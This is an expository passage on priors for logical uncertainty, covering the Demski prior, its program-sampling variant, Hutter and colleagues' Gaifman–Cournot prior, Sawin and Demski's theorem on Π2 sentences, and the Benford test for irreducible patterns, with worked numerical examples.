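The prior probability of φ is the probability that φ enters the theory at some point. Demski begins with an empty theory, so the prior is coherent over logic alone. If the theory begins with the axioms of PA, the prior is coherent over PA by the same argument.

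Although the process never ends, it settles each sentence after finitely many draws. Either φ or ¬φ can always be added to a consistent theory without contradiction. If the grammar produces each of them with probability at least one in a million, then every draw has at least that chance of settling φ, and the probability that φ is still undecided after ten million draws is at most about 0.00005.

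Demski's proof of coherence follows what can and cannot enter.

- A refutable sentence never enters, so it has probability 0. A theorem contradicts nothing in a consistent theory, so it enters the first time the grammar produces it and has probability 1.
- Suppose A implies B and A has entered. Anything that contradicts B also contradicts A, so the process can never rule out B, and B enters sooner or later. Therefore P(B) ≥ P(A).
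- "A or B" enters exactly when at least one of A and B does, and "A and B" enters exactly when both do. Therefore P(A) + P(B) = P(A∨B) + P(A∧B).

The last line of the printed proof has ∨ where it needs ∧, but the argument is sound. The third coherence axiom follows from substituting φ∧ψ for A and φ∧¬ψ for B. Their disjunction is equivalent to φ and their conjunction is a contradiction, so P(φ) = P(φ∧ψ) + P(φ∧¬ψ). The finished theory is a completion with probability 1, so the process defines a probability distribution over completions. By Gaifman's theorem, every coherent assignment has this form.

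### Longer and longer checks

No program can carry out the second step exactly, because there is no limit to how long the proof of a contradiction may be. Demski's sampling procedure instead estimates P(A) by building random theories one after another and limiting the time it searches for contradictions. In the first run it searches for one unit of time after each draw, in the second run for two units, and so on. If it finds a contradiction, it removes the sentence it just added. A run ends when the theory contains A or ¬A. The procedure counts the runs that end with each, starting both counts at 1, and its estimate is the count for A divided by the sum of the two counts. Before the first run, the estimate is therefore 1/2.

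The estimates converge to P(A). Every contradiction has a proof of finite length, so the chance that a run contains an undetected contradiction tends to 0 as the time limit grows, while the chance of a consistent run does not fall. Consistent runs therefore eventually far outnumber those with undetected contradictions, and the probability that a consistent run ends with A is P(A).

The procedure as described may never end. Suppose a run can only find proofs of up to 1,000 lines, and its theory proves A in 600 lines and ¬A in 700. The run misses this contradiction, which takes 1,300 lines to prove, but it finds one whenever it tries to add A or ¬A, so it can add neither. Garrabrant and colleagues fix this in their version by also rejecting any set of sentences for which some sentence and its negation, added separately, each lead to a contradiction within the limit.

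The Demski prior is computable only in the limit, even if the process starts from an empty theory. Any consistent sentence can be drawn first, so every consistent sentence has positive probability, including the conjunction of Robinson's arithmetical axioms. As shown earlier, a computable coherent assignment must give that conjunction probability 0.

Demski sees some merit in the unfinished estimates. If the proof of a general statement is too long to find in the time available, the procedure treats the statement like an independent one, and its probability tends to rise as more of its instances turn out to be true. Demski adds that making this precise would require further assumptions about the approximation.

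### Short sentences in place of equal weights

Suppose a pool contains only three sentences, A, B and C, exactly one of which is true. They have 3, 4 and 5 symbols, and the process draws each with weight 2^−length, so the weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. The first sentence drawn rules out the other two, so each sentence's probability is its weight divided by the sum of the weights, 7/32. This gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. Equal weights would give 1/3 each.

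If we rename the symbols so that A has five symbols and C has three, the probabilities of A and C swap, even though the mathematics is the same.

| Sentence | Symbols | Probability | Symbols after renaming | Probability after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4/7 | 5 | 1/7 |
| B | 4 | 2/7 | 4 | 2/7 |
| C | 5 | 1/7 | 3 | 4/7 |

A larger pool can weaken this preference without removing it. Suppose the pool also contains the three negations, each longer by one symbol than the sentence it negates. If ¬A is drawn first, B and C remain undecided, and a later draw decides between them. In the original notation, the probabilities of A, B and C are then about 0.46, 0.32 and 0.22.

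Preferring short sentences avoids some failures of equal weights. When Steiner's robot counted truth-table rows, each further consequence pushed a sentence's probability closer to 0. Under the Demski prior, a consistent sentence's probability is at least the chance that the grammar generates it on the first draw, however many consequences it has. "Everything is F" also starts with a positive probability, whereas equal weights on state descriptions gave it 0 in an infinite domain.

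Evidence can therefore raise the probability of a general statement, but Demski concedes that it need not tend to 1 as positive instances accumulate. For example, the sentence "0 is F, the successor of every F is F, and something is not F" is consistent as long as the axioms do not include induction for F, because there may be objects that no numeral names. The sentence therefore has positive probability, and it implies that 0, 1, 2 and every other named number is F. If it starts at 0.005 and "everything is F" starts at 0.02, no number of positive instances can raise "everything is F" above 0.02/0.025, or 80%. This limit exists because the prior violates the Gaifman condition.

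### How far two notations can disagree

Replacing one universal computer with another changes the universal prior by at most a constant factor, because either computer can simulate the other with a program of fixed length. Simple grammars have no such guarantee. For example, a pool might contain n unconnected sentences and their negations, with each negation one symbol longer. Each sentence then has probability 2/3, so all n are true with probability (2/3)^n. A second language could treat the negations as basic and express the original sentences as their negations. In that language, the same combination of truth values has probability (1/3)^n. The two probabilities differ by a factor of 2^n, which is 1,024 for ten sentences and grows without bound.

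The two probabilities are still related by a fixed power, since (1/3)^n is (2/3)^n raised to the power of about 2.71. Demski calls this weaker relation exponential dominance. P exponentially dominates Q if there are positive constants α and β such that P(x) > α·Q(x)^β for every x. Reaching a conclusion under P may then take a constant multiple of the evidence needed under Q, instead of a constant amount more. With β = 2.71, a conclusion that takes 100 bits of evidence under Q may take about 271 under P.

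Demski conjectures but does not prove that the probabilities the new prior gives to sentences about how a sequence begins are exponentially equivalent to the sequence prior that throws out programs with conflicting pairs, meaning that each exponentially dominates the other. The comparison requires expressing sequences in first-order logic. Here f1 names the sequence, f2 and f3 are functions that put a 0 and a 1, respectively, in front of a sequence, and f4 names the remainder. "The sequence begins with 0011" then becomes f1 = f2(f2(f3(f3(f4)))).

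Each direction has an informal argument. A program can read its random input as a list of sentences and print every pair that follows from them. If the sentences are inconsistent, the program eventually prints conflicting pairs, and the rule excludes it. Conversely, first-order sentences can describe any computation, with a description length proportional to the program's length. Demski considers this too informal to count as a proof. If the conjecture holds for every reasonable grammar, any two grammars agree up to a power on sentences about sequences, which would still permit large differences between them.

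### Programs that print sentences

PA has infinitely many induction axioms, and no finite set of its theorems implies all of them. If the process starts from an empty theory and uses only the language of arithmetic, it never finishes adding PA's axioms. At every stage, a later draw may contradict one of the remaining axioms. A single sentence gets positive probability because it may be drawn first, but this argument does not cover PA as a whole.

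Fallenstein, Garrabrant and Demski therefore changed the process to draw a program for a universal computer, using coin flips. In this modified Demski prior, the program prints a list of sentences, which may be infinite. If the whole list is consistent with the theory so far, the process adds all of it, and otherwise it adds none. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a consistent sentence has probability at least 2^−k if some k-bit program prints that sentence and nothing else. The same reasoning works for infinite lists, such as the axioms of PA. A short program can print these axioms, and if it has 300 bits, all of PA enters the theory with probability at least 2^−300.

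In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, Appel calls this the key advance over the original prior and gives PA as the prototypical example. The advance is smaller in the language of Demski's 2012 paper, which has unlimited spare predicates. Stephen Kleene, and later William Craig and Robert Vaught, showed that a single sentence with extra predicates can have purely arithmetical consequences that are exactly the theorems of PA. That sentence could be the first one drawn, so the original prior already gives PA positive probability in this language.

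The modified prior is harder to approximate, because a program may print a million sensible axioms and then a contradiction. At stage n, Garrabrant and colleagues' approximation draws 2^n random strings of 2^n bits, runs each as a program for 2^n steps, and searches for contradictions with proofs of length up to 2^n. Its estimates converge to the prior as n grows.

Appel thinks no prior of this kind can have a known bound on its error, because a program with a substantial share of the probability might still print φ however long one has waited. According to *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, this loss may not be serious if one gives up positive probability for infinite lists. A reasoner could still learn to trust a program by checking some of its output, without giving positive probability to its printing one particular infinite list.

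### What the programs add before the limit

Sampling programs also improves the estimates at finite stages. Suppose a program can write down a sequence of theorems φ1, φ2, φ3, ..., producing φn in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the stage-n estimate for φn tends to 1, even if the theorems' shortest proofs grow much faster than the time needed to write the theorems down.

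The reason is that the approximation sometimes draws the program that writes the theorems. If this program is 20 bits long, the probability that at least one of the 2^23 strings at stage 23 begins with it is above 0.999. The program prints only theorems, so its list cannot contradict a consistent theory. Any program drawn earlier that conflicts with the list is inconsistent with the axioms, and the search detects this once the stage is late enough. The list then enters the theory, including theorems whose proofs the search cannot yet find.

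A similar result holds for several sequences of sentences when exactly one sentence is true at each step. One example is the four sentences stating that the 10^n-th prime ends in 1, 3, 7 and 9, respectively. A program can write them down quickly, and PA proves for each n that exactly one is true, so the stage-n prices of the four tickets add up to nearly $1 for large n. The paper calls an approximation with these properties inductively coherent.

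The guarantee concerns only the number of the stage, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that computing the estimates for one stage may take exponential time or longer. The theorem also does not determine how the dollar is divided among the four tickets, so it does not justify pricing each at 25 cents.

### Predicting a biased coin

There is a strong argument that the modified prior predicts ordinary data less well than the universal prior, although both draw random programs in much the same way. Add a predicate S to the language of arithmetic, where S(n) means that the nth toss of a coin lands heads, and suppose the coin lands heads 30% of the time. A reasoner who has seen many tosses should give the next S(n) a probability of about 0.3.

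Some programs print a prediction for every toss. The data refute most of them, and the total weight of those that remain shrinks by about 0.88 bits per toss, so after 1,000 tosses it is near 2^−881. Other programs print nothing about the first 1,000 tosses and start with the next one. They need only about 20 bits to specify the number 1,000, plus a fixed number of bits for the rest of the program, so they soon have almost all the combined weight of the two groups. The first 1,000 tosses cannot refute any of these programs, so there is no reason for their predictions to be close to 0.3.

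The universal prior avoids this problem because its programs must print every bit in order, so none can skip the data. The argument against the modified prior is only a sketch, because it compares only programs that predict all the tosses so far with programs that predict none. Programs that predict some tosses and skip others might in principle restore the right answer. But to keep enough weight, they would have to make very few predictions, so the data would rarely rule out the bad programs.

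### Starting from the requirements

Hutter and colleagues took the opposite approach to Demski, first listing what a prior should do and then showing that such a prior exists. The probabilities had to fit the reasoner's existing knowledge, agree with ordinary deduction when everything is certain, and allow evidence to confirm general statements. They used higher-order logic, which allows statements about all properties as well as all individuals. A single sentence can then express the principle of induction, that any property belongs to every number if 0 has it and it passes from each number to its successor. This sentence replaces PA's infinite list of induction axioms.

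Their two main conditions are the Gaifman condition and the Cournot condition. The second is named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, a nineteenth-century mathematician who held that an event singled out in advance will not happen if its probability is zero. The Cournot condition requires positive probability for every sentence that holds in some nameable world. A world is nameable if the language has enough names to witness every difference it can describe, so if something in that world is not F, then something with a name is not F.

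Giving positive probability to every consistent sentence would be simpler, but it can conflict with the Gaifman condition. Suppose the language has only one name, a, and consider the sentence "a is F, but something is not F". This sentence is consistent because the thing that is not F may have no name. But under the Gaifman condition, the probability that something is not F equals the probability that a is not F, so the sentence must have probability 0. The Demski prior gives the sentence positive probability and therefore violates the Gaifman condition.

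Hutter and colleagues prove that if a prior satisfies both conditions, the probability of every general statement that holds in some nameable world tends to 1 as its instances are found to be true. They also prove that only priors satisfying both conditions can confirm all these statements in this way. The 80% ceiling in the earlier example therefore cannot arise under such a prior.

The existence proof starts with a list χ1, χ2, χ3, ... of the sentences that hold in some nameable world. For each i, we choose a nameable world in which χi holds and give it weight 1/(i(i+1)). The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, ... add up to 1, and the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds in which it holds. Every χi has positive probability because it holds in the world chosen for it, and the Gaifman condition holds because all the worlds are nameable. But the order of the list is arbitrary.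 If "all ravens are black" comes first, its probability is at least 1/2, but if it comes tenth, its probability is guaranteed only to be at least 1/110.

### Relative entropy and the starting distribution

A reasoner who knows the probabilities of a few sentences can combine those probabilities with such a prior, ξ, by minimising relative entropy. These sentences divide the worlds into groups, one for each combination of their truth values. Hutter and colleagues show that the method changes the total weight of each group without changing the proportions inside it. If the sentences are all certain, this is ordinary conditioning.

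Suppose ξ gives B a probability of 0.9 if A is true and 0.4 if A is false. If the reasoner knows only that P(A) = 0.7, the new probability of B is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. With equal starting weights on the four combinations of A and B, B's probability would be 1/2, as in the earlier example. Any connection between A and B has to come from ξ, because minimising relative entropy does not create one.

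Hutter and colleagues therefore reject a uniform ξ. Spreading weight evenly over the possible colours of individual ravens prevents learning, just as Carnap's equal weights do. They report a similar failure when the prior is built on any other set of quantifier-free sentences. They infer that the construction has to include general statements from the start, even if the goal is only to predict the next raven.

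Equal weights still suit particular problems. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant guesses which of three doors hides a prize, and the authors require ξ to treat the doors symmetrically, so each has probability 1/3. They add this requirement separately because the Cournot and Gaifman conditions do not imply it.

### What learning costs

The priors differ in how much they can learn and in what a program can compute. The comparison below uses the statement "everything is F", where F is a basic predicate and there are infinitely many named individuals.

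| Prior | Starting probability | After more and more positive instances | Computability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on state descriptions | 0 | stays at 0 | computable |
| Demski prior | positive | rises, but may stay below 1 | only in the limit |
| Hutter and colleagues' prior | positive | tends to 1 | not even in the limit |

To construct their distribution, Hutter and colleagues need to know which sentences hold in nameable worlds, and no program can decide this. They therefore call their paper's reasoning agent fictitious and leave open the search for workable approximations. *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, calls the distribution desirable but cites Sawin and Demski's result that it has no computable approximation.

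No program can approximate the prior in the limit. Suppose a reasoner conditions the prior on the axioms of arithmetic, in a language whose only names for numbers are numerals and sums and products of them. Because the Gaifman condition still holds, every true sentence of arithmetic gets probability 1 and every false one gets 0, as happened with PA. A program that could approximate the prior in the limit could also approximate these conditional probabilities, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

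The prior's ability to learn also depends on the language. In one possible world, all the ordinary numbers are F and the only exception is an extra, nonstandard number. If no expression names the exception, the world is not nameable and gets no weight. Hutter and colleagues consider adding an operator for "the one thing such that ...". The phrase "the one thing that is not F" then names the exception, so the world can become nameable, and the Cournot condition may require the prior to give it weight. Checking 0, 1, 2 and so on no longer covers every named number, and even infinitely many positive cases may fail to confirm that everything is F. Hutter and colleagues therefore leave the operator out of their logic, and they note that sentences using it can be rephrased.

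## Failures to learn from patterns of true and false sentences (2013–2015)

Much of what mathematicians know about unsettled sentences consists of frequencies rather than general laws. For example, about a quarter of large primes end in 3, and about 30% of the powers of 3 begin with 1. A reasoner should be able to use a known frequency to assign a probability to a single case, and to learn an unknown one from cases already settled, but coherence guarantees neither ability.

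### From a frequency to a single case

According to Hahn's note on the December 2013 workshop, Paul Christiano noticed that the Demski prior can give individual sentences the wrong probability even when it is conditioned on the fraction that are true. Suppose no axiom mentions the predicate φ, so that φ(1), φ(2), φ(3), ... can be true or false in any pattern, and suppose every sentence has the same weight as its negation. The process that builds the random theory is then as likely to draw φ(n) as ¬φ(n), so each has probability 1/2. After conditioning on the statement that exactly 90% of φ(1), ..., φ(10^100) are true, a reasoner who knows nothing else about φ should give each of these sentences a probability of 0.9.

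The Demski prior doesn't do this. As long as both φ(n) and ¬φ(n) are consistent with the statement, whichever is drawn first enters the theory, which amounts to a fair coin flip. The statement allows 10^99 false instances. About half of the flips come out false, so the process reaches this limit after about 2·10^99 flips, and the other 8·10^99 instances must then be true. If the instances came up in random order, each would have a one in five chance of being settled by a flip, and its probability would be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. But the process tends to draw short sentences first, so a flip almost always settles φ(1), and its probability stays near 0.5.

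The same thing happens with ten instances, exactly nine of which are true. If they come up in numerical order, φ(1) is the false one with probability 1/2, φ(2) with probability 1/4, φ(3) with probability 1/8, and so on. So φ(1) is true with probability 0.5, φ(2) with probability 0.75 and φ(10) with probability 0.998. The average is 0.9, but only because the high probabilities of the late instances offset the low probabilities of the early ones.

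In the large example, suppose that numbers are written in decimal and that shorter sentences come first. The instances for the roughly 10^99 numbers with at most 99 digits each get probability 0.5. These instances use up half of the allowed exceptions, which leaves about 0.5·10^99 for the 9·10^99 numbers with 100 digits. The instances for those numbers get probability 1 − 0.5/9, or about 0.944.

A reasoner that assigns probability 0.5 to every instance holds a strong and unfounded opinion about the instances together, even though each probability may look cautious on its own. It treats the first million instances as a million fair coin flips, so it is nearly certain that between 497,000 and 503,000 of them are false, although only a tenth of all instances are. Hahn describes the scheme as assigning extremely high probability to short statements being exceptions to the general trend.

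Large numbers are affected too if they have short descriptions. Hahn's example is the number c formed by the last 100 digits of the integer part of 7^(7^(7^7)) × π. Specifying a typical 100-digit number takes about 332 bits. Nothing suggests that c is special, but it has a much shorter description, so φ(c) also stays near 0.5.

Small numbers are sometimes unusual. For example, 25 of the first 100 whole numbers are prime, compared with about one in 230 near 10^100. A mathematician who knows this has a reason to treat small cases differently, and can tell which way to adjust and by how much. Hahn's example provides no such reason, because φ has no logical connection with anything else.

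The uniform measure that Carnap rejected gives each φ(n) the correct probability of 0.9 in this example. Conditioning it on the statement leaves equal weight on every state description in which exactly 90% of the instances are true, and by symmetry each φ(n) is true in 90% of those state descriptions. The uniform measure can therefore apply a given frequency to instances, even though it cannot learn one from them. The Demski prior has trouble applying a given frequency because it favours short sentences, but the same preference allows it to learn general laws.

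### What the workshop wanted from a prior

Hahn lists four properties that the participants wanted from a prior over a finite pool of sentences.

1. A program should be able to compute the prior, and to approximate quickly the result of conditioning on a new axiom.
2. As the pool grows to include the whole language, the probabilities should approach a coherent limit that does not depend on the order in which sentences join.
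3. A sentence of length ℓ should have probability at least 2^−ℓ, unless coherence forces its probability to be 0.
4. After conditioning on a statistical statement, such as "90% of φ(0), ..., φ(N) are true", each instance should have a probability of about 0.9, unless coherence demands otherwise.

The third property keeps a reasoner from dismissing a short sentence that may turn out to be true. Counting truth-table rows, as Steiner's robot does, violates it. A 20-bit sentence should get a probability of at least one in a million, but if it has 30 otherwise unrelated consequences in the pool, it gets less than one in a billion.

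Row counting satisfies the fourth property only if the pool contains no sentences linked to particular instances. If exactly nine of ten instances are true, φ(3) is true in nine of the ten rows and has probability 0.9. Adding three sentences that φ(3) implies leaves those nine rows unchanged but splits the row in which φ(3) is false into eight. The probability of φ(3) then drops to 9/17, or about 0.53.

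| Property | Equal weights on truth-table rows | Demski prior |
|---|---|---|
| quick to compute and update | probably not | probably not |
| limit that does not depend on order | no | yes |
| at least 2^−ℓ for a sentence of length ℓ | no | yes |
| 0.9 for an instance of a 90% pattern | only without linked sentences | not for short instances |

The participants spent most of their time on the fourth property, which Hahn calls subtle and hard to formalise. They considered three repairs but finished none. One was Christiano's idea of maximising a weighted sum of entropies, mainly meant to make the prior easier to compute.

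Hahn thought it more promising for the reasoner to condition on "a φ(i) drawn at random, with short sentences more likely, is true with probability 90%" than on "90% of the φ(i) are true". If the reasoner is certain that the weighted share of true instances is 90%, the weighted average of its probabilities for them must also be 0.9. Short instances have most of the weight, so their probabilities cannot all stay at 0.5. Hahn mentions that the reasoner's language cannot express the weights, although new symbols and an extended definition of coherence might make this possible. A more basic difficulty is that counting cases gives the unweighted percentage, not the weighted share, so a reasoner who has learned that 90% of the φ(i) are true still needs a prior that can use that fact.

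The last repair relied on compression. A sequence of a million truth values, 90% of them true, contains only about 0.47 bits per sentence, so about 470,000 well-chosen sentences could encode it. If fair coin flips decided those encoding sentences, about 90% of the original million would come out true. A process that drew groups of sentences, or preferred expressive sentences to short ones, might decide the encoding sentences first, and the problem might disappear. Hahn considered this repair less promising.

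### Sawin and Demski's theorem

The 80% ceiling on "everything is F" under the Demski prior suggested a different goal: a reasoner should become certain of a true general statement as it sees more and more instances of it. At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski found a drawback to this goal. Their report, which MIRI released in December 2014, shows that, under mild coherence conditions, a program whose estimates approach certainty for every true Π1 sentence must end up with low estimates for some true Π2 sentences.

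The first hypothesis is that the assignment is computable in the limit, so each probability P(φ) is the limit of a program's successive estimates. The second is that P(φ) = 1 for every true Π1 sentence φ. For a coherent assignment over PA, this is the Gaifman condition restricted to Π1 sentences, since PA proves every instance of a true Π1 sentence and each instance therefore already has probability 1. The third is that the assignment has what the report's abstract calls some plausible coherence properties, which *Logical Induction* describes as a very weak form of coherence. For the argument below, it is enough that P(φ) + P(ψ) ≤ 1 whenever PA proves φ and ψ incompatible.

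According to the abstract, such an assignment must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 sentences. One way to see why is to apply Gödel's method of self-reference to the estimates. Let χ be a sentence equivalent to

"after every stage there is a later stage at which the program's estimate for χ is below 1/100".

This is a Π2 sentence, because anyone can check the estimate at a given stage by running the program.

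Suppose χ is false. Then from some stage N on, every estimate for χ is at least 1/100. Let σ be the sentence that expresses this fact about N. It is a true Π1 sentence, so P(σ) = 1. But PA proves that σ and χ are incompatible, so P(χ) = 0. This is impossible, because estimates that stay at or above 1/100 cannot converge to 0.

So χ is true, and the program's estimates for χ therefore fall below 1/100 infinitely often. Since the estimates converge, the program gives this true sentence a limiting probability of at most 1/100.

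The argument also works with thresholds other than 1/100. Suppose the threshold is 2^−2000, which might take 50 bits to write, and the rest of the sentence takes 1,000 bits. The sentence is then 1,050 bits long, so the workshop's third property requires its probability to be at least 2^−1050, but its probability is at most 2^−2000. Therefore, no prior that satisfies Sawin and Demski's hypotheses can have the third property for the whole language.

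A small change lowers the probability to exactly 0. Let χ′ be equivalent to "for every k there is a stage after k at which the estimate for χ′ is below 1/k". If χ′ were false, then for some k every estimate after stage k would be at least 1/k. This statement would again be a true Π1 sentence incompatible with χ′, so P(χ′) would be 0 and the estimates could not stay at or above 1/k. So χ′ is true, and its estimates converge to 0. The assignment is therefore dogmatic about a true sentence, in Gaifman and Snir's sense.

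The coherence hypothesis needs to be weak because, as *Logical Induction* notes, no assignment can be fully coherent, certain of all true Π1 sentences and computable in the limit. A coherent assignment that is certain of the true Π1 sentences is coherent over a stronger theory, PA plus all those sentences. The proof that no program computes a coherent assignment over PA also works one level higher, where it shows that no program computes a coherent assignment over this stronger theory even in the limit.

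The weaker hypotheses can all be satisfied together by assigning probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence and 0 to every other sentence. A program can approximate this assignment by guessing 1 for a Π1 sentence until it finds a counterexample. Incompatible sentences never both get probability 1, because they are never both true. The assignment is still a bad one, since it gives probability 0 to both the twin prime conjecture and its negation.

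### Which demand to give up

The Demski prior does not become certain of every true Π1 sentence. If the process starts from PA, the first sentence it draws may be "PA is inconsistent", so the probability of the true sentence "PA is consistent" stays below 1 however many numbers the reasoner checks. *Logical Induction* accepts the same limitation for its algorithm, which is approximately coherent, computable and not dogmatic, and therefore cannot become certain of every true Π1 sentence.

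Certainty about all true Π1 sentences seems the most reasonable requirement to give up. It is a very strong demand because it covers the consistency of every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including theories far stronger than PA. A mathematician who has found no contradiction in such a theory has some evidence that there is none, but few would say that searching through proofs should eventually remove all doubt. Checked cases can also mislead for a very long time. The number of primes below x is smaller than the logarithmic integral, a standard estimate, for every large x checked directly, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes larger.

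Hutter and colleagues instead gave up computability, even in the limit.

Disbelief in χ′ extends to other true sentences. If the twin prime conjecture is true, then "χ′ and there are infinitely many twin primes" is also true, and its probability can't exceed that of χ′ if conjunctions are never more probable than their parts. This weakens the case for accepting disbelief in some true Π2 sentences on the grounds that χ′ is an artificial sentence about the reasoner's own estimates. A reasoner might also need an accurate opinion about how its own estimates behave, and here it is certain of something false about them.

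Weakening coherence further doesn't look promising. Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring only that a reasoner who has learned A and "A implies B" be certain of B, and allowing probabilities to be assigned to inconsistent worlds. But "σ implies not χ" has a short proof, so a reasoner could learn it early. The argument then still holds as long as the probabilities of χ and its negation add up to 1.

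### Leading digits of numbers too large to compute

In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) proposed a test for reasoners that have to discover the frequency of true sentences and answer before a deadline. Sawin and Demski's theorem doesn't cover this case because it concerns the probabilities that a reasoner approaches after unlimited thought. Hahn's example doesn't cover it either, because there the prior is given the frequency.

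The test uses numbers that grow extremely fast. Write 3↑¹k for 3^k, and define each further arrow operation by repeating the one before it:

3↑ⁿ1 = 3, and 3↑ⁿk = 3↑ⁿ⁻¹(3↑ⁿ(k−1)).

Then 3↑¹3 is 27, and 3↑²3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. The next number, 3↑³3, is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below it. According to the paper, it is unlikely that anyone will ever know its first digit. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, nevertheless proves or refutes "the first digit of 3↑³3 is 1", so every coherent assignment over ZFC gives it probability 1 or 0.

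The principle of indifference suggests 1/2 if the options are "true" and "false", or 1/9 if they are the nine possible first digits. The paper argues for log10 2, or about 0.301. Under Benford's law, which describes many naturally occurring collections of numbers, the first digit is d with frequency log10(1 + 1/d), which is log10 2 for d = 1. Powers of 3 provably follow this law. The first digit of 3^k is 1 exactly when the fractional part of k·log10 3 is below log10 2, and these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 because log10 3 is irrational. Of the first 20 powers of 3, starting with 3 itself, six begin with 1.

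If 30.1% of the sentences in a sequence are true, a reasoner who always gives the same answer gets the following average penalties. The penalty for each sentence is the squared difference between the answer and the truth value.

| Answer | Alternatives it treats as equal | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | true, false | 0.250 |
| 1/9 | nine first digits | 0.246 |
| 0.301 | none | 0.210 |

Someone who buys 1,000 tickets for a first digit of 1 at 50 cents each can expect to lose about $199, and someone who sells 1,000 at 11 cents each can expect to lose about $191.

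A program M passes the Benford test if it runs within a fixed time limit and its probability for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is 1" converges to log10 2 as n grows. The test takes this limit over a sequence of different sentences, with a single answer for each, whereas most earlier work took it over successive estimates for one sentence. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, the published version of the paper, that if a sentence belongs to a class whose members have been true 25% of the time, a quick answer should be close to 0.25, but a test of only a method's eventual answers doesn't require this.

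### Patterns that look like coin flips

A program can pass the test just by having 0.301 written into it, which proves nothing, so Garrabrant and colleagues ask for a program that finds the right probability for every sequence of the kind they call an irreducible pattern.

A frequency alone does not determine the right probability. One whole number in three is divisible by 3, but 1/3 is a poor probability for "111 is divisible by 3", because adding up the digits settles the question. The numbers in the Benford test, which have the form 3↑ⁿ3, are a better example. The last digits of the powers of 3 repeat in the cycle 3, 9, 7, 1, so a quarter of those powers end in 7. But every 3↑ⁿ3 ends in 7, including 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, because the exponent always leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. A reasoner who assigned probability 1/4 to "3↑³3 ends in 7" would miss this simple pattern.

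The definition excludes such patterns by testing every subsequence that a program can pick out quickly. Number the sentences over ZFC as φ1, φ2, φ3, ..., and let T(N) be a time limit that grows with N. Let S be an infinite set of numbers such that ZFC proves or refutes φN for every N in S, and some program can recognise the members of S within the time limit. Then S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every program W and every m ≥ 3,

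|r − p| < c·K(W)·√(log log m)/√m.

Here K(W) is the length of W in bits, and r is the proportion of provable sentences among the first m members of S that W accepts within the time limit. (If W accepts fewer than m members, there is nothing to check.) If c were 1, W were 10 bits long and m were a million, r would have to be within about 0.016 of p.

Each part of the bound reflects how real coin flips behave. The proportion of heads in m flips typically differs from its expected value by an amount of order 1/√m. The extra factor √(log log m) comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes the largest deviations as the flips continue. The factor K(W) allows larger deviations for longer programs, because there are many of them and some will pick out unusual subsequences by luck. The 2015 paper proves that if independent flips of a coin with bias p decided which sentences were provable,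 S would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1.

Whether a pattern is irreducible depends on the time limit T. If T allows enough time to compute the truth values directly, one program can select the true sentences and another the false ones, so no p strictly between 0 and 1 meets the condition. The right probability depends on how much computation is allowed, as in MacFie's treatment of primality.

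### The algorithm and its proof

To choose a probability for φN, the algorithm looks for a reference class, a set of sentences that includes φN and has a stable frequency of truth. It tries the probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1, and goes through all pairs of programs X and Y that have fewer than log2 N bits and accept N within the time limit. X defines a possible reference class, and Y picks out part of it as a check.

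For each pair, the algorithm goes through the sentences that both programs accept and searches for proofs and refutations. It stops at the first sentence that it cannot settle in the time T(N). Skipping the hard sentences would leave a sample of easy ones, which might have a different frequency. If it has settled Q sentences by then, and F is the proportion that are provable, the score of a candidate probability P for this pair is the larger of

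K(X) and |F − P|·√Q / (K(Y)·√(log log Q)).

A score is low only if the reference class is simple and the frequency is close to P. For each P and each Y, the algorithm finds the X with the lowest score. Then, for each P, it takes the highest of these scores over all Y, and it outputs the P for which this highest score is lowest.

Suppose X has 20 bits, Y has 5 bits and accepts every sentence, and 30% of the settled sentences are true. For P = 0.3, the second quantity is 0, so the score is 20. For P = 0.5 and 10,000 settled sentences, the second quantity is only about 2.7, so the score is also 20 and this pair gives no reason to prefer either probability. The two scores start to differ at around 650,000 settled sentences, and with 100 million, the score for 0.5 rises to about 234.

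Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, along every irreducible pattern with probability p, the algorithm's answers converge to p.

- If P is as close as possible to p, taking X to be Z keeps the score below some constant C whatever Y is, because irreducibility limits how far the frequency can stray in any part of the pattern.
- If P differs from p by some fixed amount, taking Y to be Z pushes every score to C or above once N is large enough. An X with at least C bits has such a score already. The finitely many shorter ones all find frequencies close to p, and for them the second quantity grows roughly as √Q.

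For large N, only probabilities close to p can have a worst-case score below C, so the algorithm's answer is one of them.

The theorem also applies to the sequence made by repeatedly putting two negation signs in front of a provable sentence ψ. These sentences are all provable and form an irreducible pattern with probability 1, so the algorithm's answers on them converge to 1. If ψ is refutable, the answers converge to 0.

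### What the theorem assumes about the digits

The proof doesn't establish that this algorithm passes the original Benford test. That would require the sentences about the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 to be an irreducible pattern with probability log10 2, which is a conjecture. First, a proportion of log10 2 of these numbers must begin with 1. The powers of 3 have this property, but the numbers 3↑ⁿ3 are a thin selection of them, and the last digits show that such a selection can behave quite differently from the whole. Second, it must be impossible for any program to pick out, within the time limit, a part of the sequence with a different frequency.

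The published paper says that the first part seems likely and is not too important, since any sufficiently fast-growing sequence that satisfies Benford's law would work as an example. This is fair for the general theorem, which doesn't mention digits. But without the conjecture, 0.301 is only a well-informed guess about these numbers, based on their resemblance to other powers of 3.

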